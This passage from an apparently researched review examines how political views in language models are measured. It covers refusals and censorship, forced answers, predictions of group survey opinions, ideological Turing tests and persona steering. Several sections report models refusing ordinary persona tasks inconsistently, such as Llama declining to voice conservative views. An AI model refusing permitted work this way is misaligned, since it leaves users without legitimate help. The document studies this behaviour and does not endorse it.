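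Refusals of persona prompts also suggest a learned and rather crude reaction. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, told seven models, including GPT-4, to answer as each of 162 kinds of people or named individuals. The stated reason for refusing was sometimes that the model couldn't do the task and sometimes that it couldn't be the person, and some refusals included no reason. On questionnaires about social attitudes, GPT-4 refused 22.82% of the time when told to answer as Rosa Luxemburg, the revolutionary socialist, and 97.85% of the time as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician. Its stated reason for refusing to be Haider, that it couldn't respond as a real person, applies equally to Luxemburg.

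Small differences in wording had large effects too. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time when the prompt used "black person" and 3.00% of the time when it used "african-american person". The two terms don't cover exactly the same people, but a lack of knowledge can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A better explanation is that training made the model react to particular words. A study that drops these refusals would compare the two personas on different sets of questions.

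A model that follows a policy of staying balanced should give similar replies whichever group a question is about. In the human rights study, the rate of hedging depended on the group in four of the seven models. No model hedged about slavery or torture, and the models hedged most about the right to take part in elections. Adding "Given their history" to the questions increased hedging in every model. Javed and colleagues infer that the models reflect real political disputes more than human rights law, which gives these rights to everyone.

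Which group a question concerned affected hedging more than whether that group was stateless or lived amid conflict. Hedging was uncommon, and no group received hedged answers to more than 6 of the 23 questions. But the pattern shows that a hedge can carry political content. A model that affirms one people's right to return home but gives arguments for and against another's treats the two differently, even though it opposes neither.

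### Censorship and missing knowledge

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that models avoid. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They call refusals "hard censorship" and the omission of important facts "soft censorship", but they don't claim that every case is deliberate.

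The researchers sorted the refusals by their probable source. An error message, or the same prepared text in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal that the model words differently each time more likely comes from its training. A filter can block a reply regardless of what the model has learned, so a blocked reply is not evidence about the model's knowledge or politics.

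Refusals made up only 3.3% of all replies, but they were more common about certain people and in certain languages. DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, refused most often when asked about Chinese figures. DeepSeek, for example, refused to describe Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about Russians and had very high refusal rates in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so models from outside authoritarian states can also refuse to discuss domestic politics. Most of the other models showed no such pattern.

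Counting only refusals would miss cases where a model answers but leaves things out. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted things that other models mentioned. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model failed to mention a crime or an achievement that at least 80% of the models had reported. Most of the models were Western, so this standard may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. Models that wrote shorter replies, including Wenxiaoyan and Claude, also tended to omit more. For accusations and praise concerning international crimes, the models reached the 80% threshold on only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, too few for a firm comparison.

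Censorship can also reach a model through its training text, without any decision by its developer. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when the prompt used simplified Chinese characters, the standard script in mainland China. The effect disappeared with traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Some refusals in the study came from ignorance, since the model replied that it didn't know the person. Asking again in another language helps test whether ignorance is the cause. If a model describes a politician accurately in English but refuses in Russian, it has the knowledge and refused for some other reason.

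It can be harder to recognise that a model is unable to answer when its refusal looks like a safety measure. *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B on 126 political statements, telling each to answer as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative. Gemma took on both roles fairly readily, but Llama often refused the conservative one, especially on contentious social issues. When Kabir altered the models' activations to push them towards conservative answers, Gemma gave more of those answers, while Llama mostly gave more refusals.

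Kabir then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, many of them tied to a recognisable concept. On average, a political statement activated about 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Gemma had hardly ever refused before, but it refused much more often on most topics when Kabir switched off 71 of its most important political features. Kabir concludes that Llama refuses because it lacks the internal resources to reason from a conservative standpoint.

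The experiment shows that a loss of ability can lead to refusals, but it is weaker evidence about why Llama refuses. Switching off 71 features may have damaged Gemma more generally, and Kabir reports that the altered model sometimes failed to follow instructions. Switching off 71 unrelated features would show how much of the effect is specific to politics. The ratio of 7.3 also counts every feature active on the statements, whether or not it related to politics. In addition, Llama's autoencoder came from the base model rather than the post-trained one.

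Llama may be reluctant to play conservatives because it is unable to, or because its training marked conservative views on contentious subjects as risky. Its behavior would look much the same in either case, and both explanations could be true. The altered Gemma often gave generic safety replies, so inability may be one trigger for trained refusals. If Llama can accurately report what conservatives think about the same issues, it probably doesn't lack the knowledge, though it might still be unable to argue from their standpoint.

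### Does forcing an answer reveal a lean or create one?

Many researchers get around refusals by requiring the model to pick an option. Some think this reveals a lean that post-training has hidden. Others think the requirement creates the lean, because the model has to choose even if it has no settled position.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B were equally noncommittal by default but chose very differently when pressed, which is some evidence of a hidden lean. If pressure alone caused their choices, it's not obvious why it would affect them so differently, although they could have different answering habits.

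But forced answers depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B reversed some of theirs when Röttger and colleagues changed a word or two of it. Answers also depend on the response format. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues gave eleven models scenarios that set human rights against other aims, and the answers on a rating scale differed noticeably from those in open text. If answers in both formats simply reflected the same underlying position, they should agree more closely.

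A model's habit of answering in a certain way can also be mistaken for a political view. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how several models voted on 48 Swiss referendums. Grok voted "yes" on only 3 and Mistral on 8, which the study attributes to an aversion to change rather than to ideology. When the researchers supplied the full text of each proposal, Grok's "yes" votes rose from 6% to 25%, so some of its earlier opposition may have come from a lack of information. The models also rarely abstained, even on votes where at least one major party had recommended neither "yes" nor "no", so a low abstention rate is weak evidence that a model has settled views.

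If a model's forced choices reflect a hidden lean, they should pass reliability tests like those of Ceron and colleagues, but they would fail if they reflected only an answering habit.

Stable answers aren't enough to show a default worldview, since a model could have a fixed way of guessing. Its forced choices should also match the answers it gives when it is free to refuse. If a model refuses a question in 90 runs out of 100 and takes a side in the other ten, those ten answers should mostly agree with the forced one. A useful control is to make the model choose between invented policies with no political content. If it is just as consistent there, the test is probably measuring its answering habits.

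Researchers can also look for the lean before they apply any pressure. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues study models' activations because written answers may not match internal representations. They use several political dimensions, since a single left-right axis can mix up different concepts. Researchers could train a probe on a model's activations as it answers some questions freely, then apply the probe while the model refuses others. If the probe predicted the side that the model later chose under pressure, the lean probably existed before anyone forced an answer.

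The probe might be detecting something else, such as which side usually phrases the question that way. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the signal in the activations and check that the forced choice changed with it. The result could differ between questions, because a model may have a firm but unstated preference on abortion and choose almost at random on farm subsidies.

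## Testing what a model knows about a group's opinions

A model that won't take a side on abortion may still know how Catholics or Republicans answer questions about it. Researchers test this knowledge by having the model predict a group's survey answers. They can check these predictions even when the question is contested, because pollsters have recorded what the group said.

Researchers ask a model to predict a group's whole distribution of opinions because the most common answer can leave out much of the group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a Pew question on whether belief in God is important for being a good and moral person. In the survey, 54.8% of people answered "important" and 45.2% "not important". A model that predicts only "important" matches the majority but misses the views of almost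 half the public.

### Three ways to get a distribution

Meister and colleagues compared three methods:

- They ask for a single answer and read off the letter probabilities, as in OpinionQA (the log-probability distribution).
- They have the model write 30 answers in a row, such as "ABBBAABDD…", as if it were sampling from the group, and count the letters.
- They have the model write out the percentages (the verbalized distribution).

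The researchers first tried the methods on a task where the prompt supplies the relevant knowledge. They told GPT-4 the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the prompt gives heads a probability of 70%, the model's next token should be "H" with a probability of 70%. But GPT-4's next-token probabilities were often far from the figure in the prompt. The percentages it wrote out and its written sequences of 30 flips were much closer. GPT-4 could therefore state a distribution that its single answers didn't follow.

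Each letter in a written sequence can depend on the letters before it, so the sequence is not equivalent to 30 separate answers. The probability of heads changed with position in the sequence, so GPT-4 may have been balancing earlier flips.

### How accurate the three methods are

Meister and colleagues then gave five models questions from three datasets. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. They chose another 100 from GlobalOpinionQA because countries disagree about them. For the third dataset, which was new, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, and the researchers grouped the respondents by party and sex.

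They measured error with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If a group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options and the model's split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the differences are 30, 10, 10 and 30 points. Half their sum is 40 points, or 0.40, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. Unlike with the alignment score, a lower number is better and the order of the options makes no difference.

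| Model | Written percentages | 30 written answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The letter probabilities did worse than giving every option the same share, which would have produced an error of 0.363, mainly because they put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Flattening GPT-4's letter probabilities halved its error to 0.273. The researchers used the true answers to decide how much to flatten, which makes the result look better than it should, but the improvement suggests that the probabilities contained useful information. Flattening hardly reduced Llama's error.

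Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = (error of the 30 written answers / error of the written percentages) − 1

The gap is about 44% for Claude 3 Opus (0.325 / 0.226 − 1), about 21% for GPT-4 and about 9% for GPT-3.5. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign, because it can result from inaccurate percentages. GPT-3.5's written answers were about as inaccurate as Claude 3 Opus's, but its gap is smaller because its percentages were worse.

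Noise also accounts for some of the gap. Even 30 answers drawn at random from the real human distribution had an average error of 0.115, so a model that sampled perfectly from its own written percentages would still show a gap on average. Noise could explain much of GPT-3.5's 9%, but it is less likely to explain Claude 3 Opus's 44%.

The figures average two kinds of prompt, one that only named the group and one that also gave the group's real results on five other questions. The name alone is the better test of what a model already knows, because the added results help it answer. On the global questions, the error of Claude 3 Opus's percentages was 0.275 with the name alone and 0.208 with the added results.

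Meister and colleagues also had several hundred crowd workers estimate the percentages for the two American datasets. The workers' error was 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers don't consider the models' lower error very impressive, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party. More surprisingly, the workers were not significantly better at estimating their own group's answers. Someone can evidently hold a worldview without knowing how common its parts are, so estimating percentages and speaking from a worldview are different skills.

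### Estimating a public and playing its members

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found a similar contrast in newer models and linked it to post-training. They used 59 questions about economics from a 2019 Pew survey and three pairs of base and post-trained models. In the estimation task, a model wrote out a group's percentages. In the emulation task, the model repeatedly answered interview questions in its own words as one member of the group, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options.

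| Model pair | Estimation error: base | Estimation error: post-trained | Emulation error: base | Emulation error: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training improved the estimates in two of the three pairs. It made emulation much worse in all three, because the post-trained models' interview replies were too alike. The base models were better at emulation but still not good at it, since an even spread would have had an error of 0.271. Claude Opus 4.6, which did only the estimation task, had an error of 0.142, about half that of an even spread.

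Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model asked for percentages responds as a helpful assistant answering a factual question. In an interview, the Assistant has to play somebody else, which in their view narrows the range of replies. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that post-training makes all of a model's text less varied.

Whether a model is better at describing people's answers or simulating them probably depends on its training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models describe human answers more accurately than they simulate them, while models built to predict human behaviour tend to do the reverse. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating distributions of answers and last at describing them.

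### "Speak vs. Know"

Liu, Kaneko and Chu used verbalized percentages in their 2025 comparison of models with national publics because these percentages are more accurate. They have since questioned this practice in *Speak vs. Know* (2026). They argue that the percentages show what a model knows about people, which they call the knowledge distribution, while its log-probabilities determine what it answers, which they call the behaviour distribution.

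The test used questions from the World Values Survey and covered Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B. When the prompt named a country, the answer a model described as most common there differed from the answer it was most likely to choose as a typical person from that country on 37% of questions on average. For example, a model might write that most people in the country would choose "very important" but choose "rather important" when told to answer as a typical person from there.

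Most of the paper's results concern behaviour in this narrow sense, where the prompt has told the model to simulate a named group. That makes it an answer on request, which can differ from the model's default. The researchers also ran the test without naming a group, however, and the two distributions disagreed about as often:

| Model | Different most likely answer, no group named | Different most likely answer, country named |
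|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.9% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 43.8% | 39.5% |

The first column is the study's closest comparison of default answers with knowledge. On average, a model's own most likely answer differed from the one it predicted would be most common among people on 38% of questions. But even this prompt included the instruction to "simulate an answer", so the answers aren't pure defaults. The written percentages were also spread so evenly that the top option may often have led by too little to rule out a disagreement caused by a small change.

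The researchers measured this spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same share. On the World Values Survey, people's answers averaged 0.766. When no group was named, the models' written percentages were a little too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 for Qwen, 0.42 for OLMo and 0.51 for Llama.

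Written percentages seem to do better than letter probabilities almost entirely because they better reflect this spread in a public's answers. With the country named, the percentages had alignment scores of 0.843 to 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the letter probabilities. But when Liu and colleagues compared only the model's most likely answer with the country's most common one, giving partial credit for near misses, the two methods did about equally well.

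### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues propose combining the log-probability distribution L and the verbalized distribution V into a balanced distribution D:

D = w × L + (1 − w) × V

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The researchers illustrate the two formats with a question about the importance of family. The written percentages are 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, so the first option leads. The letter probabilities are 21%, 65%, 10% and 4%, so the second leads. With a weight of 0.2 on the letter probabilities, the mixture is about 36%, 41%, 14% and 9%. The second option leads, as it does in the model's answers, but the distribution is still nearly as spread out as the written percentages.

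A program chooses w to keep the mixture as close as possible to the written percentages, with a penalty whenever the mixture's leading option differs from the model's most likely answer. A larger penalty moves the mixture further towards the letter probabilities.

The researchers tested this on the three datasets Meister and colleagues used, adding GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to the three open models. With the group named in the prompt, the written percentages had the same leading option as the model's answers on 71.6% of questions. The mixture raised this to 95.6%, but the average distance from the human distribution grew from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture's entropy (0.73) was close to that of people's answers (0.75).

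The program chose the mixture's weights partly to achieve the rise to 95.6%, so the rise is not independent evidence that the mixture describes the models better. The mixture could be useful to someone who wants simulated respondents, but it is less useful for separating knowledge from default answers because it blends the two. Reporting both distributions and how often they agree keeps the two distinct.

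### Why Mongolia came second

A strange ranking helped prompt the study. With no country named, OLMo's written percentages matched Mongolia second best of 66 countries and territories, after the United States, although its training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolia ranked high because its people's survey answers were spread almost evenly across the options, as were OLMo's percentages. The table compares OLMo's alignment scores with those of a distribution that gives every option the same share.

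| Country | OLMo's written percentages | Even spread | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

OLMo's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost equal, but its improvement over an even spread of answers is nearly four times as large for the United States. The same artefact made base models appear to represent Americans with low incomes. Researchers can guard against it by reporting the score of an even spread next to the model's score for each country or group.

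With the balanced distribution, Mongolia fell from second to tenth place for OLMo and by 11.3 places on average across the six models. The Netherlands rose by 15.2 places and Germany by 12.2. To check the new rankings, Liu and colleagues used BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different cultures that covers 11 of the countries. The balanced scores tracked the models' accuracy on BLEnD more closely than the verbalized scores did in 10 of 12 comparisons. This is only modest support for the new rankings, since all 12 comparisons use the same 11 countries, which don't include Mongolia.

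### Predicting one person's opinions

Group percentages don't show whether a model knows how one person's beliefs relate to each other. *PRIMEX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) tested this more directly, using answers from 858 US residents to 30 Pew questions about food and medicine, economic inequality, and what America will be like in 2050. They also explained nine of their answers in writing and completed the Primals Inventory, which measures general beliefs about the world.

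GPT-4o and Mistral 7B then predicted the answers of 428 of these people. In the easier version, the models received nine of a person's opinions from all three surveys and predicted the other 21. In the harder version, they received ten opinions about food and medicine and predicted 20 about inequality and the future. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information about the person | GPT-4o, same topics | GPT-4o, new topics | Mistral 7B, same topics | Mistral 7B, new topics |
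|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 42.4 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 39.7 |
| Demographics and opinions | 45.2 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 40.1 |
| The same plus Primals | 46.2 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.0 |
| The same plus explanations | 48.1 | 40.2 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| All of these | 48.3 | 40.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |

Explanations helped both models most when the topics were the same. Primals scores helped GPT-4o slightly and made Mistral less accurate. On new topics, adding all the extra information to demographics and opinions improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Some of these gains were statistically significant but were too small to show that the models could work out a person's politics from their general view of the world.

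The models may have predicted poorly because the task is hard. People's opinions are only loosely related to their Primals scores. One of the stronger correlations, between seeing the world as good and expecting children to have a better standard of living, was 0.34. The researchers also deliberately chose questions that divide the public, and they didn't measure how well people could make the same predictions.

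When the models were given only demographic information, they were slightly more accurate for people who see the world as good (a correlation of 0.15). Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues interpret this as a sign of the models' default values. But when Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the Primals Inventory to newer models, the models rated the world as less good than people do on average. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies tested different models. Still, how accurately a model predicts someone is at best indirect evidence that it shares that person's outlook.

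### Questions with documented answers

Parties and religions publish much of what they stand for, so researchers can test a model's knowledge of them without a survey. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) uses 4,788 positions that 64 German parties submitted to the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire. Given a proposition, a party and an election year, the model predicts whether the party agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Other studies have used the same questionnaire to find out which party a model's own answers resemble, but this test scores only the model's predictions about the parties. A model could therefore answer like the Greens by default and still score well on the conservatives.

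Models can also have partial knowledge of party positions. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on ten issues and eight parties, four from each of two countries. The researchers asked about each party separately, then asked which of a country's parties put the most and the least emphasis on an issue. The models could order parties by emphasis even when they couldn't place each party's position separately. The researchers had told the models to admit when they weren't confident about a party's platform, so caution might have affected the answers about individual parties more than the comparisons.

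Models get quite different scores on tests of religious doctrine depending on the task. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and Islamic law. Average scores ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest. *JaleesBench* (2026) reports that the best model was right only 68% of the time on IslamicLegalBench, which covers legal reasoning in seven schools of law. The tests used different questions, but recognising a correct option is generally easier than reasoning from a school's principles.

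"What does Islam teach?" may also have several correct answers, because the schools disagree. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) therefore tests models on the rulings of each of the four main Sunni schools, in English and Arabic. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar were better at declining to answer when they didn't know. Every model did worse in Arabic, which suggests that a test in one language can't establish how much a model knows in another. If a question doesn't name a school, the answer depends on which school the model favors by default as well as on what it knows. Abdelaal and colleagues tested for such preferences and found that they varied between models.

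### The ideological Turing test

Someone can recite a church's doctrine without being able to sound like a member. In a 2011 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test people on the second ability. He called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass as human. A person passes by stating opposing views as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold them.

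Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. If the readers couldn't tell, he would receive about a sixth of the votes.

Short written versions of the test are easy for people to pass. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment in which 902 Americans, about half of them pretending, wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans. Another 746 people guessed which statements were real and did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. A statistical model was right about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed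 from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

If ordinary people usually pass the test, a language model that passes it would show little more than familiarity with each party's best-known positions. An hour of questions from people who hold the view would be a much harder test.

In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used a different criterion. They asked 1,200 people in the UK, 200 from each side of three disputed topics, for reasons for and against their own position. People from the other side then rated the reasons. An argument against the writer's own position passed if these raters agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. The researchers found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. They tested only people, but the criterion would suit language models well because the raters don't have to guess who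 wrote each argument.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Judges in an ideological Turing test might therefore reject a model's statement because it sounds like a machine, even if it represents their views accurately. Researchers could reduce this problem by having a model reword the real believers' statements too.

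Polished writing can also raise a model's ratings. In a study by Herbold and colleagues, reported by 404 Media, participants found models' impersonations of British public figures more authentic than the figures' real answers. Herbold said the comparison was a bit unfair because the politicians were speaking off the cuff on television. Sounding authentic to a general audience is also weaker evidence of knowledge than satisfying people who share the speaker's views.

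Extra training makes the results even harder to interpret. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, trained an open model on political discussions from Reddit to write partisan comments. Even convincing comments from such a model can't show what it knew before that training.

### Understanding, memorised polls or stereotypes

Pew and the World Values Survey publish their results, so a model's training data may include the percentages that researchers ask it to predict. Memorised results are a kind of knowledge, but they won't help the model much with a question that nobody has polled.

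The book ratings help separate these possibilities, because Meister and colleagues collected them for their study. Naming the group in the prompt cut the error of GPT-4's written percentages on the OpinionQA questions from 0.400 to 0.181. On the books, it slightly raised the error of GPT-3.5's written answers, from 0.215 to 0.226. All the models had more difficulty adapting to groups on the books than on politics, and so did the crowd workers. Memorised polls could explain the models' difficulty but presumably not the crowd workers', so party membership may just be a poor guide to what people want to read.

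The date of a survey matters too. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a poll from 2019, while the models' training text ran to 2024 or 2025. A model that had memorized the old poll could score better than one that knew how opinion had changed since. Surveys carried out after a model's training would be a fairer test.

Stereotypes are harder to rule out because they are often partly right. When the prompt named Democrats, the five models predicted on average that 25% would be very likely to read a given book and 13% very unlikely. The real figures were 12% and 33%. The crowd workers also overestimated how much Democrats read, though by less. When Grief-Albert and colleagues simulated interviews, post-trained models about doubled the real differences between groups, while base models reduced them to about 70% of their real size.

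Researchers would miss this kind of error if they only asked a model which group supports a policy more. If 55% of one party and 45% of another support a policy, a model that predicts 80% and 20% has the order right but makes the gap six times as large as it is. Researchers can detect this by comparing the predicted gap with the real one. Accurate predictions of the gaps on newly written questions would be good evidence of understanding, especially if the model had to infer a group's answers from that group's views on other subjects.

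## Persona prompts and how far they move a model's answers

Social scientists took an early interest in persona prompts because they hoped that models could stand in for some survey respondents.

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues prompted GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, with short first-person biographies of thousands of real Americans who had taken part in national surveys. The biographies had lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican" and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers compared the candidate to whom GPT-3 gave the higher probability with the person's reported vote. The two matched for 85% of people in the 2012 election, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

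The biographies included each person's party and ideology, so the task was often easy. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in each of the three elections. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it matched 59%, 62% and 53%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In a harder test, GPT-3 received a person's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. Its predictions were related to the other answers about as strongly as real people's answers were, including where the relationship was weak. This is better evidence that the model had learned how views go together than a correct guess about how a strong Republican votes would be.

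A simulated sample can also resemble the public even when the personas contribute little. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares simulated samples with human data split into two halves. The simulated samples often predicted the correlations in one half about as well as the other half did. But the settings that most often predicted better than the human half tended to use little or no demographic information.

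### Four kinds of persona prompt

Researchers use "persona" for prompts that give the model very different amounts of help.

| Form | Typical content | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "You are" followed by a group, job or ideology | What such people think |
| Biography | Age, sex, income, churchgoing, sometimes party | How such a life relates to the question |
| Instruction to pretend | A request to play a member of a group | What such people think, and a willingness to act the part |
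| Statement of beliefs | A paragraph or more setting out a worldview | How the stated beliefs apply to the question |

A full statement of beliefs tests instruction-following more than knowledge, because it gives the model the worldview that other forms of persona prompt leave it to work out. One persona that Bućan and colleagues wrote, a revolutionary economic leftist, believes that wealth is stolen through the way society is organised and that an economy can be moral only if people own it in common. A model that reads this and then supports higher taxes on the rich has followed its instructions, but it needn't have known beforehand what socialists think, as it would if it were given only the label "socialist".

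Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models personas written either as short labels or as descriptions of several sentences. The longer descriptions usually moved the larger models further towards the economic extremes, while models with fewer than 8 billion parameters responded similarly to both forms. The small models probably had the most to gain from an explanation of the ideology, but they seem to have been unable to apply it to each proposition.

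Any change to a prompt can shift a model's answers a little, so a persona study needs to check that personas have a larger effect than ordinary rewording. Luz de Araujo and Roth compared their 162 one-line persona labels with 30 paraphrases of an instruction telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. In every model, answers on all seven attitudes they measured, including altruism and traditionalism, varied more between the labels than between the paraphrases.

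### Twelve worldviews and seven models

Bućan and colleagues ran their steering experiment in May 2026 with twelve personas, each described in 70 to 250 words. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths, from moderate to radical. The researchers put each persona in the system prompt and also ran a baseline without one. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered 70 items ten times under each of the 13 conditions, giving 63,700 responses.

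The personas accounted for 88% of the variance in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from tradition to progress. Differences between the models' average scores accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. The length of a persona alone doesn't explain the effect. DeepSeek moved 3.9 points from its baseline on the 100-point scales when given a 228-word persona with no political content, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most extreme personas.

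Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that personas account for so much of the variance partly because the study used personas that cover the whole political range. Suppose one model always scores 6 points higher than another. If the personas move both models 3 points up or down, the personas and the models each account for half of the variance. If more extreme personas move both models 40 points up or down, the personas account for more than 99%, even though the models still differ by 6 points.

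Bućan and colleagues argue that the experiment's design guaranteed the high figure for personas but not the low figure for models, because models whose answers didn't change with the persona would have raised it. This is only partly right. The experiment could have shown that personas fail to change some models' answers, and it didn't. But it can't show that the models' default differences are small in absolute terms, since in the example the models' share falls from 50% to under 1% just because the personas become more extreme.

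Sakhawat and colleagues seemed to find the opposite: differences between models accounted for 90% or more of the variation in their audit. But, as Bućan and colleagues point out, that analysis held the persona fixed and varied the wording of the test, whereas their own held the wording fixed and varied the persona. How much the persona appears to matter compared with the model tends to depend on how widely a study varies the persona. The audit is more relevant to people who use a chatbot without a persona, because they get the model's default. A company can largely override that default by writing a political system prompt.

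Differences in how the models responded to particular personas accounted for another 8% of the variance on the economic axis and 5% on the society axis, more than differences between the models' average scores did. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview moved furthest from their baselines, by an average of 33 points, and DeepSeek moved least, by 24.

Stronger personas shifted the models' answers in more similar ways. The researchers measured how far each model's answer to every item shifted, then correlated these shifts between models. The average correlation was 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate personas, depending on the direction, and 0.66 to 0.81 for the most extreme. This may be because a more explicit statement leaves less for the model to fill in from its own knowledge. Larger shifts are also easier to distinguish from random variation, which would raise the correlations even if the models didn't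 interpret the stronger personas more similarly.

### Displacement and proximity

Steerability can mean how far a model moves from its baseline (displacement) or how close it gets to the position the persona calls for (proximity). The two measures can give opposite results for which direction a model is more steerable in. Suppose a model starts at 60 on an axis from 0 to 100. A persona that calls for 100 moves it 32 points to 92, which is 8 points short. A persona that calls for 0 moves it 50 points to 10, which is 10 points short. The model is much more steerable towards 0 by displacement, but slightly more steerable towards 100 by proximity. As a share of the distance available, the two movements are almost equal, at 80% towards 100 and 83% towards 0.

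Bućan and colleagues found this kind of reversal on the economic axis. The table gives the averages for the most extreme persona in each direction.

| Persona | Displacement | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

The models moved further when given the right-wing persona but ended closer to the target when given the left-wing one. All the models except Grok started on the economic left, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing target. A reader who saw only how far the models moved could wrongly conclude that they adopt right-wing personas more readily.

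Bućan and colleagues also explain the social results by the models' baseline, but the baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian persona did and also brought them closer to its target. Their questionnaire has a separate government axis that runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, and the models started near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona took them to about 6, or 89% of the way to that end of the axis, while the libertarian persona took them to about 85, or two thirds of the way to the other end.

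The models therefore followed the authoritarian persona more completely, at least as this questionnaire scores it. This difference may reflect the test more than the models, because a consistent libertarian could reject some of the answers that count towards liberty and doesn't have to be culturally progressive, although the target in the table required it.

### Extreme personas and unusual combinations

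A stronger persona does not always move a model further. On the economic axis, five of the seven models scored further left with the middle-strength left-wing persona than with the radical one. Neutral answers don't explain the difference, since they made up only 1.9% of replies to the radical persona. Bućan and colleagues take the pattern as evidence against pure sycophancy, because a model that only mirrored the prompt should keep moving as the prompt becomes more extreme. They suggest that safety training or a limit to what the model has learned might be responsible, but their data can't confirm either.

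A model that played the role well could produce the same pattern. A revolutionary who rejects private ownership may disagree with modest regulation because it leaves private ownership in place, but a questionnaire would probably score that disagreement as more right-wing.

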